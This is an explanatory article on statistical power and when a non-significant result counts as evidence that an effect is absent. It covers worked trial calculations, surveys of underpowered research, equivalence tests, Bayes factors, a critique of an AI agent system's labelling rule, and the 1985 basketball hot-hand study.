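# Statistical power and concluding that an effect is absent

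## How a test can miss a real effect

Statistical power is the chance that a statistical test detects a real effect of a given size. It matters most when a test finds no significant effect. Suppose a trial finds no significant difference between a new drug and a placebo. The drug may not work, but a trial with few patients, or with a crude measure of their health, would probably have had the same result even if it did. Readers cannot tell which of these happened from the result alone. The same problem arises whenever people want to show that something is absent, such as a side effect, a shooting streak in basketball, or a dangerous ability in an AI system.

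### Two ways to be wrong

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement being tested, which is usually that there is no effect. In the drug trial, the null hypothesis is that patients recover at the same rate with the drug as with the placebo. The researcher collects data and calculates a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as far from it as these. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, or that rejecting it has a 3% chance of being a mistake. According to *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015), the second misreading leads many researchers to badly overrate their evidence.

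Before seeing the data, the researcher also fixes a significance level, often 5%. If the p-value is at or below that level, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant. Otherwise the result is non-significant. The significance level is therefore the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the theory behind such rules. Ronald Fisher's earlier significance tests involved only the null hypothesis, but Neyman and Pearson also considered how a test would perform if a specific alternative were true. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) described two possible errors, rejecting a true null hypothesis (now called a Type I error) and accepting a false one (a Type II error). They compared the trade-off between these errors to Laplace's problem of how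 many judges' votes a court should require to convict. Requiring more votes protects more innocent people but also frees more guilty ones, and we cannot decide mathematically which mistake is worse.

They proposed holding the first risk at a chosen level and then picking, from all the tests with that level, the one that most often rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. That frequency is the power of the test, which equals one minus the chance of a Type II error. The philosopher Deborah Mayo notes in *Statistical Theatre* (2019) that they had not yet coined the word "power".

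A test has a single significance level, but its power depends on the size of the effect. A trial that would almost surely detect a drug that raises the recovery rate by 40 percentage points has almost no chance of detecting one that raises it by a hundredth of a point. Neyman (1957), in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, said that a treatment with a success rate of 0.500001 instead of 0.5 is not worth thinking about, and that the experimenter has to decide how large an advantage would be. That size is now usually called the smallest effect of interest. It is the smallest effect that would change a decision or a belief, and it is chosen before anyone sees the data. A study is underpowered if it has too little power to detect an effect of that size. For medical trials, *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) sets the threshold at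 80% power.

### A trial that misses four times in five

Suppose that 20% of patients recover without a certain treatment and 30% recover with it. A researcher who does not know this recruits 100 patients, treats 50 of them, and compares the two groups using a two-sided test (one in which a large difference in either direction counts against the null hypothesis) at the 5% level.

How big a difference does she need to see? If the null hypothesis is true, both groups share one recovery rate, and Neyman and Pearson advised estimating it from the two groups together. Here that gives about 25%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance difference between two such groups, is then

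√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.087

Chance differences follow a bell curve fairly closely, and only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from its centre. So the result is significant only if the groups differ by at least 1.96 × 0.087 ≈ 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

But the true difference is 10 points. In repeated trials the observed differences would scatter around 10 points, with a standard error of

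√((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)/50) ≈ 0.086

The bar of 17 points lies (0.170 − 0.100)/0.086 ≈ 0.81 standard errors above that centre. A bell curve has about 21% of its area beyond such a point, so the power is about 21%. (Significant results in the wrong direction add less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

Suppose the sample matches the true recovery rates exactly, so that 10 of the 50 untreated patients recover and 15 of the 50 treated patients do. The p-value is 0.25, which is far from significant. With 10 recoveries in the untreated group, the treated group would need 19 for the test to reject the null hypothesis. The researcher can therefore detect the effect only in a sample that happens to exaggerate it.

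To get 80% power she has to shrink the standard error. A bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so the true difference must sit 0.84 standard errors above the bar, and the bar is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero. The true difference must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors. With a difference of 0.10, the standard error has to be 0.10/2.8 ≈ 0.036, and solving for the group size gives

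n ≈ 0.37 × (2.8/0.10)² ≈ 290

where 0.37 is the sum 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 from before. That is 290 people per group, nearly six times the original trial.

### What raises and lowers power

The table changes one thing at a time in the small trial and recomputes the power by the same method.

| Trial | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 20% against 30%, 50 per group, 5% level | 21% |
| Larger effect: 20% against 40% | 59% |
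| Larger effect: 20% against 50% | 89% |
| 100 per group | 37% |
| 200 per group | 64% |
| 10% significance level | 31% |
| 1% significance level | 8% |
| Same 10-point gap, more noise: 50% against 60% | 17% |
| Same 10-point gap, less noise: 5% against 15% | 38% |

Power depends most on effect size. Increasing the sample size helps more slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so a researcher needs roughly four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Noise also lowers power. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when its rate is near one half, so a 10-point gap is harder to detect there than near zero. With a measured quantity such as blood pressure, noise comes from differences between people and from measurement error, and halving its standard deviation raises power as much as quadrupling the sample.

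A stricter significance level reduces power, and Neyman thought researchers adopted one without checking how much power they lost. He described the typical advice of his day as saying that 5% was too lenient and 1% should be used instead, that small samples were nothing to fear, and that 15 trials of the treatment would be enough. He then considered a treatment that succeeds 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Such a test has a 9% chance of detecting the benefit. If the treatment succeeds 70% of the time, the chance is still only about 30%.

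The choice of test also affects how often a real effect is missed. Neyman and Pearson worked through a case with five observations and a 1% significance level, where the mean is known and the real standard deviation is double the hypothesised one. The best test misses the discrepancy in 42% of samples. Another test, which they suspected people often used, misses it in 49%, with the same data and the same rate of false alarms. For designs too complicated for a formula, researchers can measure power by simulation, adding an effect of known size to artificial data and counting how often the test detects it.

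### What "not significant" does to belief

Imagine someone who hears only that the trial found no significant difference. How far should this lower her confidence that the treatment works? Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, answer by treating a hypothesis test like a medical one. A doctor who gets a negative test result asks how often sick patients test negative and how often healthy patients do. The ratio of those two frequencies is a likelihood ratio: how probable the data are under one hypothesis divided by how probable they are under another. For a non-significant result it is

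likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − significance level)

The ratio is the chance of a non-significant result if the effect exists, divided by the chance of such a result if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds in favour of the effect by this ratio gives the updated odds.

In the trial with 50 people per group, the ratio is 0.79/0.95 ≈ 0.83. Someone who began at even odds between a 10-point benefit and no benefit ends at odds of 0.83 to 1, so her belief in the benefit falls only from 50% to about 45%. With 290 per group, the ratio is 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, and her belief falls to about 17%.

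The conclusion also depends on how confident a person was before the trial. Someone who was 80% sure of the benefit would still be 77% sure after the small trial, and 46% sure after the large one. So even a test with conventional power can leave a confident believer close to undecided, even if they reason correctly.

These figures also apply to only one size of effect. Suppose the treatment raised recovery from 20% to 25%. The trial with 290 per group has only about 30% power to detect that, and its non-significant result would lower belief in a 5-point benefit from 50% to 42%. The trial doesn't support a conclusion of "no effect", because the result is strong evidence against the larger benefit but very little evidence against the smaller one.

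### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A non-significant result is at least weak evidence against an effect of a given size whenever the test's power to detect that effect is higher than the significance level, because the likelihood ratio is then below one. It is strong evidence only if the test would very probably have found an effect of that size. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally. People usually mean that failing to find an effect counts for little, and whether that is true depends on the power.

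Neyman put a number on "very probably". He argued that acting as if the null hypothesis were established after a non-significant result is as justified as rejecting it after a significant one only when the power against an appreciable effect is large, "say .95 or greater". He complained that agricultural researchers routinely treated interactions between treatments as non-existent because a test had not found them, when the test often had only about an even chance of detecting an interaction that existed. Neyman was concerned with the reliability of decisions, not degrees of belief, but likelihood ratios also support his argument. At a 5% level and 95% power, a significant result favours the effect by 19 to 1, and a non-significant one counts against it by 19 to 1. At 80% power, the ratios are 16 to 1 in favour and less than 5 to 1 against. In the running example, 95% power would require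 about 485 people per group.

All of this assumes that the reader knows only whether the result was significant. Bayarri and colleagues warn that the answer from the matching formula for significant results changes once the p-value is known, and the same applies here. In the small trial, the sample that matched the true rates had 10 recoveries in one group and 15 in the other. Those data are about twice as probable if the rates are 20% and 30% as they are if both rates are 25%, so belief in the benefit should rise from 50% to about 66%, even though the researcher has to report the result as non-significant. If the two groups had recovered at the same rate, the result would also have been non-significant, but belief should have dropped to about 34%.

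In *Neyman, Power, and Severity* (2014), a post on her blog Error Statistics, Mayo uses this extra information without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. She observes that ordinary power describes the worst case, a result that only just missed significance. She instead considers how probable a worse fit with the null hypothesis would have been if the effect existed. When the small trial shows equal recovery in the two groups, a true 10-point benefit would have produced a bigger difference in the treatment's favour about 88% of the time, which is fair evidence against a benefit of that size. When the trial shows 10 recoveries against 15, the probability is one half, which should not count as evidence of absence. In practice, researchers more often argue for absence with confidence intervals or equivalence tests, which also use the size of the observed difference.

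Some researchers calculate power after a study by assuming that the true effect equals the one they observed. As *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* explains, this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. A result exactly at the significance threshold always has an observed power of 50%, whatever the sample size. The closer a non-significant result is to the threshold, the higher its observed power, so the results that look most like an effect would seem to be the best evidence against one. The effect size in a power calculation therefore has to come from a source other than the study's own result.

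### How much power studies have

In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated the power of the studies in the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. For a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation, when comparing two group averages), the mean power was 0.48. If such an effect existed, the chance of a significant result was about the same as the chance of getting heads with a fair coin, as Cohen (1992) remarked in *A Power Primer*. He blamed the neglect of power on a small and mathematically difficult literature, going back to Neyman and Pearson, and wrote a handbook to make the subject easier.

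It does not seem to have helped much at first. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do studies of statistical power have an effect on the power of studies?*, examined the same journal 24 years later and found that median power for a medium effect had fallen from 0.46 to 0.37. They attributed the fall to procedures that adjust the significance level. Only 2 of the 64 experiments mentioned power, yet the researchers generally interpreted a non-significant result as confirming the null hypothesis. Rossi (1990), in *Statistical Power of Psychological Research*, analyzed 6,155 tests from three journals from 1982 and found somewhat higher power for medium effects, at 0.57, but power of 0.17 for small ones.

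Power looks lower in political science. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) collected 16,649 hypothesis tests from 351 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the estimates of many others. They took the combined estimate in each meta-analysis as the true effect, and counted a test as having at least 80% power if that effect was at least 2.8 times the test's standard error. About one test in ten met this threshold. The median power was about 10%, and at that level a reader who thought an effect was 50% likely to exist should still think it 49% likely after a non-significant result.

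A study designed to find an effect larger than the combined estimate may have had enough power for its own purpose. But even when Arel-Bundock and colleagues multiplied every effect by five, a third of the tests still had less than 50% power. Journals also prefer significant results, and this selective publication inflates the combined estimates, which makes the tests look more powerful than they are. As in the worked example, significant estimates exaggerated the effect. Among those with the right sign, the median was three times the combined estimate.

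They also asked 131 political methodologists, who guessed on average that 43% of tests in the field's leading journals had at least 80% power.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered an explanation for this kind of optimism in their 1971 paper *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*. They argued that professional psychologists expect a small random sample to resemble its population much more closely than it does, and so choose samples that are too small. In one question, they asked how many animals a student should use to repeat an experiment that had found a surprising, highly significant result with 40 animals. The median answer was 20. Even if the first result had measured the effect exactly, a repeat with 20 animals would have had only slightly better than an even chance of reaching significance.

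The paper gave few details about its method and sample. Peer Community In, a service that reviews research plans, called it "shockingly sparse on details" when recommending a planned replication by Hong and Feldman. Later survey evidence is consistent with the paper's findings. In *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, 89% of 214 respondents overestimated the power of specific designs to detect a small effect, and 95% underestimated the sample they would need.

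## Seventy-one medical trials that found no benefit

Low power does particular harm in medicine, because a trial that finds no benefit can lead doctors to abandon a treatment that works. In *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978) re-examined 71 "negative" randomized trials, which had found no significant benefit, to see how likely each had been to detect an improvement worth having.

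*Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Moher, Dulberg and Wells, 1994) reports that the 71 came from a collection of 300 trials published in 20 journals. All of them compared two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, and the 71 dated from 1960 to 1977. Freiman and colleagues considered relative improvements of 25% and 50%. If 30% of patients die on the standard treatment, a 25% improvement lowers the death rate to 22.5%, and a 50% improvement to 15%. They assumed a one-sided test at the 5% level, which counts only differences in the hoped-for direction and so makes significance slightly easier to reach than a two-sided test does. Even so, a trial with that death rate would need about 585 patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting the smaller improvement, and about 130 for the larger.

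Most of the trials were too small. Sixty-seven of the 71 had more than a 10% risk of missing a true 25% improvement, and 50 had more than a 10% risk of missing a 50% improvement. Lowering the required power from 90% to 80% makes little difference. Five trials had 80% power to detect the smaller improvement, and 22 had it for the larger.

Freiman and colleagues also calculated a 90% confidence interval for the improvement in each trial. The interval included a 25% improvement in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34. These counts are lower than the counts based on power because a confidence interval also depends on the trial's result. At least ten trials had too little power to detect a 25% improvement reliably, but their confidence intervals excluded one.

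Doctors cited the 1978 paper more than 700 times over the next 16 years, but trials did not clearly get larger. Moher and colleagues examined all the randomized trials in three leading journals from 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. Of 70 simple two-group trials with negative results, 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% had that much power to detect a 50% difference. These percentages did not improve consistently over time. But the share of negative trials that described a sample size calculation rose from 0% in 1975 to 43% in 1990. Moher and colleagues also warned that even a 25% difference may be a lot to expect from a treatment, in which case these figures overstate how many trials had enough power.

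### From "not significant" to "no effect"

The statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial with a non-significant result "negative", because the word suggests that the trial has shown that there is no difference. One of their examples compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed. A test at the 5% level would give a significant result just as often if there were no difference, so a non-significant result was no evidence either way. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure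 rate.

Altman and Bland's other main example of this mistake concerns clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant effect, but reviewers who combined the trials found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blamed the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment's value.

The mistake is still common, at least in psychology. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result, published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the result as meaning there is no effect, and that between 54% and 62% say so explicitly about people in general and not just the participants. Only 4% to 8% mention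 that there might be an effect the study could not find.

The higher range includes soft phrases such as "the groups were similar", which some readers would accept. When an article discussed several non-significant results, the coders usually picked the most revealing statement, so the figure is closer to the share of articles with at least one mistaken statement than to the share of statements that are mistaken. Murphy and colleagues found no significant change between the three years, but by their own argument this does not show that there was no change.

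They also point out that the true effect of almost anything is unlikely to be exactly zero. It is more useful to ask whether the effect is too small to matter. To answer that, a researcher has to specify the smallest effect that would matter, and none of the 599 articles did.

### Excluding an effect that would matter

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example runs her larger trial, with 290 people per group and 80% power to detect a 10-point benefit. Before starting, she asks doctors how much benefit would justify the treatment's cost and side effects, and settles on 10 percentage points as the smallest effect of interest. Fifty-eight people (20%) recover in the untreated group and 64 (22.1%) in the treated group. The difference is 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points and a p-value of 0.54.

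The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from −4.6 to 8.7 points. Because the whole interval lies below 10, she can reject any benefit large enough to justify the treatment. She can't conclude that the treatment does nothing, since the interval also contains a 5-point benefit and a 4-point harm. If she had stopped at 50 people per group, with 10 recoveries against 15, the interval would have run from about −7 to 27 points, too wide to reject either a harm or a worthwhile benefit.

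This argument works only if she chose 10 points as the smallest benefit worth having before she saw the results. Otherwise, she could see that the interval ends at 8.7 and then set the threshold at 9.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, explain how to turn the comparison into a formal test, using a method that Donald Schuirmann published in 1987. An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin in either direction, and the researcher has to reject this to conclude that the effect is small. This takes two one-sided tests, one against a benefit as large as the margin and one against a harm that large, and both must be significant.

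With a margin of 10 points, the observed difference lies (10 − 2.07)/3.38 ≈ 2.3 standard errors below the upper limit, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. It lies 3.6 standard errors above the lower limit, so that p-value is smaller still. Both are below 5%, and she can conclude that the true difference is less than 10 points in either direction. If the difference were really 10 points or more, she would draw this conclusion at most 5% of the time. The same calculation is available from a 90% confidence interval, here −3.5 to 7.6 points: the test succeeds whenever that interval lies entirely within the margins. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests uses up 5% on its own side.)

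Equivalence tests can also be underpowered. With a margin of 5 points, this one fails, with a p-value of 0.19 against the upper limit. When about a fifth of patients recover, 290 people per group give a 90% interval about 11 points wide, which is too wide to fit between −5 and 5. Even if the treatment did nothing, she would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

A researcher can run both kinds of test on the same data. With 10,000 people per group, a 2-point difference would be significantly above zero and significantly below 10 points, so the effect would be real but too small to matter. If neither test is significant, an effect large enough to be interesting is still possible (Lakens, 2017), and the researcher has to say that she doesn't know whether there is one.

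### Bayes factors and the choice of prior

A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data support the null hypothesis over a rival, which neither method does. It is a likelihood ratio in which a hypothesis may cover a range of effects. The researcher averages the probability of the data over that range, using weights, called the prior, that reflect how plausible each effect size was beforehand.

If the rival hypothesis is a benefit of exactly 10 points, the Bayes factor is a plain likelihood ratio, because there is nothing to average. The invented trial's result is about 13 times as probable if the treatment does nothing as if the benefit is 10 points. The Bayes factor changes a great deal for other rival hypotheses. In the table, a range such as "0 to 20 points" means that every benefit in that range is treated as equally plausible.

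| Benefit, if the treatment works | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 10 points | 13 |
| Exactly 5 points | 1.2 |
| 0 to 10 points | 1.4 |
| 0 to 20 points | 2.7 |
| 0 to 40 points | 5.4 |
| 0 to 80 points | 11 |

The data are the same in every row. A prior that extends to 80 percentage points (the maximum possible when 20% recover anyway) puts most of its weight on benefits that the data contradict. This lowers the average likelihood of the data under the prior, which makes the null hypothesis look better by comparison. A vague prior therefore favours the conclusion that there is no effect, though it may seem cautious.

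*A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses common cut-offs. A Bayes factor above 3 for the null hypothesis supports it, and one below 3 in either direction is inconclusive. By that standard, the invented trial is inconclusive with a prior of 0 to 20 points and supports the null hypothesis with a prior of 0 to 40. Gao and colleagues found support for no effect in 22 of 35 fertility trials. Their prior allowed a treatment to multiply the odds of success by as much as seven, so some of that support comes from comparing the null hypothesis with very large effects.

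A Bayes factor measures how much the data should shift the odds between two stated hypotheses, not the probability that the treatment does nothing.

In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (2023), Perneger and Gayet-Ageron examined 169 non-significant main results that six leading medical journals published in 2021. For each result, they calculated a likelihood ratio comparing "no effect" with the effect that the research team had assumed when choosing its sample size. The median ratio was about 116 in favour of no effect, and 52% of the ratios exceeded 100. Only 15 results favoured the assumed effect.

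This may overstate the progress since 1978, because researchers often plan for large effects. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, studied 23,551 trials and estimated that the great majority had much less power to detect their treatments' actual effects than the 80% or 90% claimed for the assumed effects. A trial can therefore be strong evidence against the benefit its designers hoped for but weak evidence against a smaller one that would still help patients. Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios*, found the same pattern in 732 meta-analyses with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. Seventy-five percent supported no effect over a large effect, but only 20% supported no effect over a small one.

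Some "negative" results point towards a benefit. In *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 169 results and found that in 26 of them the new treatment had more than a 90% probability of being better than the control. In one leukaemia trial the probability was 96%, although the original researchers had reported no significant difference. These figures come from a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes, including zero, as equally plausible, so the probability of benefit is roughly one minus the one-sided p-value. Someone who began with serious doubts about the drug should end up less convinced, though the overall count changed only slightly when Efthimiou and colleagues used a sceptical prior.

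### Power calculated from the result

Moher and colleagues instead recommended that researchers who had not planned their sample size calculate afterwards how much power the trial had to detect a clinically important difference. Similar advice was widespread. Hoenig and Heisey listed 19 applied journals with articles that recommended calculating power after an experiment, and two of the journals had a policy of asking for it.

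Many researchers went further and calculated observed power, which is the power a trial would have if the observed effect were the true one. Some statistical software prints it automatically. Observed power only restates the p-value, because both depend only on z, the observed effect divided by its standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Observed power is the probability that a repeated trial would fall beyond either limit, assuming that results follow a bell curve centred on the observed z. A p-value of 0.10 therefore always gives an observed power of 38%, and a p-value of 0.25 always gives 21%.

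The invented trial had 80% power to detect the benefit that mattered, and its confidence interval excluded that benefit. Its p-value was 0.54 and its observed power was 9%, and a reader who saw the 9% might wrongly dismiss the trial as too small. Observed power is meant to show that a result was non-significant despite high power. Hoenig and Heisey point out that it can never do this in ordinary tests, because a non-significant result always has low observed power.

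They found a related fault in power calculations that fix the effect size but take the noise from the data. If two trials have the same number of patients and the same observed difference, and neither result is significant, the trial with less noisy measurements has a larger z, so it gives more evidence of an effect. It also has more power to detect an effect of any given size, so someone who judges by power would call it the stronger evidence for *no* effect.

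These criticisms do not make every power calculation done after a study useless. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that timing alone does not make a power analysis invalid. Researchers can still calculate whether a design could detect an effect of a given size, as Freiman and colleagues did for improvements of 25% and 50%. It is difficult to draw a conclusion about the effect from that result.

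### High power and data that favour the effect

The epidemiologist Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, argued against using power to interpret completed studies at all, partly because an analyst can easily adjust it. Greenland had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over whether gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, increased the risk of suicidal behaviour. The opposing expert said that the trials had 80% power to detect an increase in risk. This calculation assumed that the drug multiplied the risk by 3.18, a figure the expert chose to give 80% power, and that the risk without the drug was 0.22%, a rate taken from trials of all epilepsy drugs.

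In the gabapentin trials themselves, one of 2,029 patients on placebo (0.05%) had the side effect. At that rate, the power to detect a doubling of risk was under 10%. The trials recorded three cases in total, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.15 to 8.8, so they provided almost no information about the side effect.

Greenland's other reason applies even when the analyst chooses the effect size honestly. Suppose a test has 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest. As the previous section showed, an effect of that size must be 2.8 standard errors, so if it exists the bell curve for z is centred on 2.8. If there is no effect, the curve is centred on zero. Now suppose the trial gives z = 1.9. The p-value is 0.057, so the result is non-significant. But 1.9 is much closer to 2.8 than to zero. The height of a bell curve at a distance d from its centre is proportional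 to exp(−d²/2), and so

likelihood ratio = exp(−0.9²/2) / exp(−1.9²/2) ≈ 0.67/0.16 ≈ 4

The result is about four times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 80% confident that the effect exists. If she knew only that the result was non-significant, she should be 17% confident.

The point halfway between the two centres is 1.4, and any z between 1.4 and 1.96 is non-significant yet favours the effect. When an effect of this size is real, 20% of trials give a non-significant result, and z falls in this range in three-fifths of them. The range disappears only when power reaches 97.5%, because the second curve is then centred on 3.92 and the halfway point is 1.96. Every non-significant result then favours the null hypothesis over the effect. Neyman demanded at least 95% power, which is close to this level, but the conventional 80%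 is well below it.

Greenland's illustration was an imaginary safety trial in which 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 on placebo. The risk is 1.5 times as high, with a p-value of 0.07. The trial has over 85% power to detect a doubling of risk, yet the data favour a doubling over no increase by 2.3 to 1, and the confidence interval, 0.97 to 2.33, includes both. Non-significant results in real trials can also favour the planned effect over no effect. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's most extreme case was a trial of surgery on fetuses with a hernia of the diaphragm. Babies in the surgery group were 1.27 times as likely to survive to leave intensive care. This result was non-significant but favoured the planned effect by 5 to 1.

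Deborah Mayo replied to Greenland on her blog in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016). She did not dispute the example, but attributed the mistake to people misreading power analysis. Her reply has some merit, since high power does limit how often a procedure misses a real effect over many trials, but it does not show what one particular result supports. For judging a single result, Greenland recommended also reporting a p-value for the alternative. In the safety trial, the p-value for a doubling of risk is 0.20, so the data do not reject that alternative.

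### A rule for calling hypotheses refuted

Some AI systems now draw such conclusions automatically. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that test hypotheses about medical scans. The agents plan an analysis, measure structures in images of hearts or brain tumours, and write and run the statistical code. A fixed rule then labels each hypothesis "supported" if the result is significant in the predicted direction and "refuted" if it is significant in the opposite direction. If the result is non-significant, the rule labels the hypothesis "refuted" when the power to detect a smallest effect of interest is at least 80%, and "underpowered" when it is lower.

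This rule is better than calling every non-significant result a refutation, the error Stoffl and colleagues set out to prevent. One of their hypotheses was tested by comparing 13 patients with 86, with a power of 38%, and under the rule it is correctly not rejected. The rule also uses an effect size chosen in advance, so it avoids the circularity of observed power. But it combines non-significance with high power in the way Greenland warned about.

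Suppose that in the invented trial 77 treated patients had recovered instead of 64. The benefit would then be 6.6 points and z would be about 1.9. Since the trial had 80% power to detect a 10-point benefit, the rule would label a 10-point benefit "refuted". The right label would be "inconclusive", because the data favour a 10-point benefit over no benefit by about 3.5 to 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 13.4 points, and the equivalence test fails with a p-value of 0.16.

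Because the rule requires a non-significant result, it also makes an effect harder to declare negligible as trials become larger and more precise. Hoenig and Heisey explained this problem in 2001, following Schuirmann. For recovery rates of about 20% to 30%, the table shows the largest observed benefit at which each method would still let a researcher conclude that the true benefit is below 10 points.

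| People per group | Power to detect 10 points | Non-significant with at least 80% power | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 60% | never | 2.5 points |
| 290 | 80% | 7.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 600 | 98% | 4.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 3.0 points | 7.5 points |

With 1,600 people per group, an observed benefit of 4 points is very strong evidence that the true benefit is below 10. The equivalence test excludes a 10-point benefit, but the VERITAS rule labels the hypothesis "supported" because 4 points is significantly more than zero. With 180 people per group, the rule can make a different error. If the two groups recover at the same rate, the equivalence test excludes a 10-point benefit, but the rule's label is still "underpowered".

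Stoffl and colleagues describe equivalence testing as the direct forerunner of their labels, and their agents already report an effect size and a 95% confidence interval for every hypothesis. The rule could therefore compare that interval with the smallest effect of interest instead of using power. Their benchmark of 64 hypotheses would not have revealed the fault, because the reference answers use the same labels and the same 80% threshold. A system can score perfectly by applying the rule correctly, even where the rule leads to the wrong conclusion.

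## The 1985 study that found no hot hand in basketball

Basketball players and fans often say that someone who has just made several shots has a "hot hand", meaning that their chance of making the next shot has temporarily risen. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky looked for this effect and did not find it, as they reported in *The Hot Hand in Basketball*. Psychologists came to treat the hot hand as a standard example of a mistaken belief, although the case against it rested largely on non-significant results.

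Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky first surveyed 100 keen fans at Cornell and Stanford, and 91% said that a player has a better chance of making a shot after making the last two or three than after missing them. On average, the fans guessed that a player who makes half his shots would make 61% of his shots just after a hit and 42% just after a miss. Sixty-eight percent expected a similar effect in free throws, and 84% thought it important to pass the ball to someone who had just made several shots in a row. Professional players with the Philadelphia 76ers held similar views.

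### Looking for streaks in a list of shots

A player's record is a list of hits and misses. The null hypothesis is that every shot has the same chance of going in, whatever happened before it. If there is a hot hand, hits should cluster together more than this predicts. Wardrop (1995), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball*, gives an invented record of 20 shots, with H for a hit and M for a miss:

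HMHMM MHHHM HHHMM HMHHH

The player makes three shots in a row on three occasions, which may look like streak shooting. The simplest check is to compare his hit rate after a hit with his hit rate after a miss. He makes six of the 11 shots that follow a hit (55%) and five of the eight that follow a miss (63%). Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky made this comparison for each player, and compared the hit rates after two or three hits with those after two or three misses.

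They also calculated the serial correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely each shot's result matches the next. For a list of hits and misses, it nearly equals the difference between the two hit rates. Here it is −0.08, whereas the fans' guesses of 61% and 42% imply about 0.19.

The runs test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of hits or misses. A streaky player has longer runs, and therefore fewer of them. This record has 11 runs, while 12 hits and 8 misses in random order would produce 10.6 on average. So the record shows no sign of streakiness, despite the three sets of three hits.

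Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky foresaw the objection that their tests might lack power, because a few short hot spells in a long record of ordinary shooting might barely change the serial correlation or the number of runs. They therefore added a test that they expected to be more sensitive. They divided each player's record into sets of four shots and counted the sets with three or four hits, with two, and with one or none. A player who always has a 50% chance makes exactly two shots in 37.5% of sets. If he instead shoots at 70% half the time and 30% the other half, in spells much longer than four shots, the figure falls to 26%, and he has more sets at both extremes. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from those expected, shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

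This was a reasonable response, but they did not work out how often the new test would detect a hot spell of a given size. Other researchers later measured this with simulated shooters.

### The 76ers, the Celtics and the Cornell players

The largest data set covered about 3,800 shots by nine 76ers in 48 home games of the 1980–81 season. On average, the players made 51% of their shots after a hit and 54% after a miss, the opposite of what the fans expected. The runs test gave no support for streak shooting, and none of the nine chi-square tests on the sets of four shots came close to significance. The players' hit rates also varied no more from game to game than chance predicts, so they did not seem to have hot nights either. Less extensive records from the New York Knicks and the New Jersey Nets showed the same pattern.

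With this many shots, the gap between the two hit rates has a standard error of slightly under 2 percentage points, so the data rule out an average gap anywhere near the fans' 19 points. But Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky acknowledged that a player who feels hot may attempt harder shots, and that the other team may guard him more closely. Either would lower his hit rate after a hit and could hide a real improvement in his shooting.

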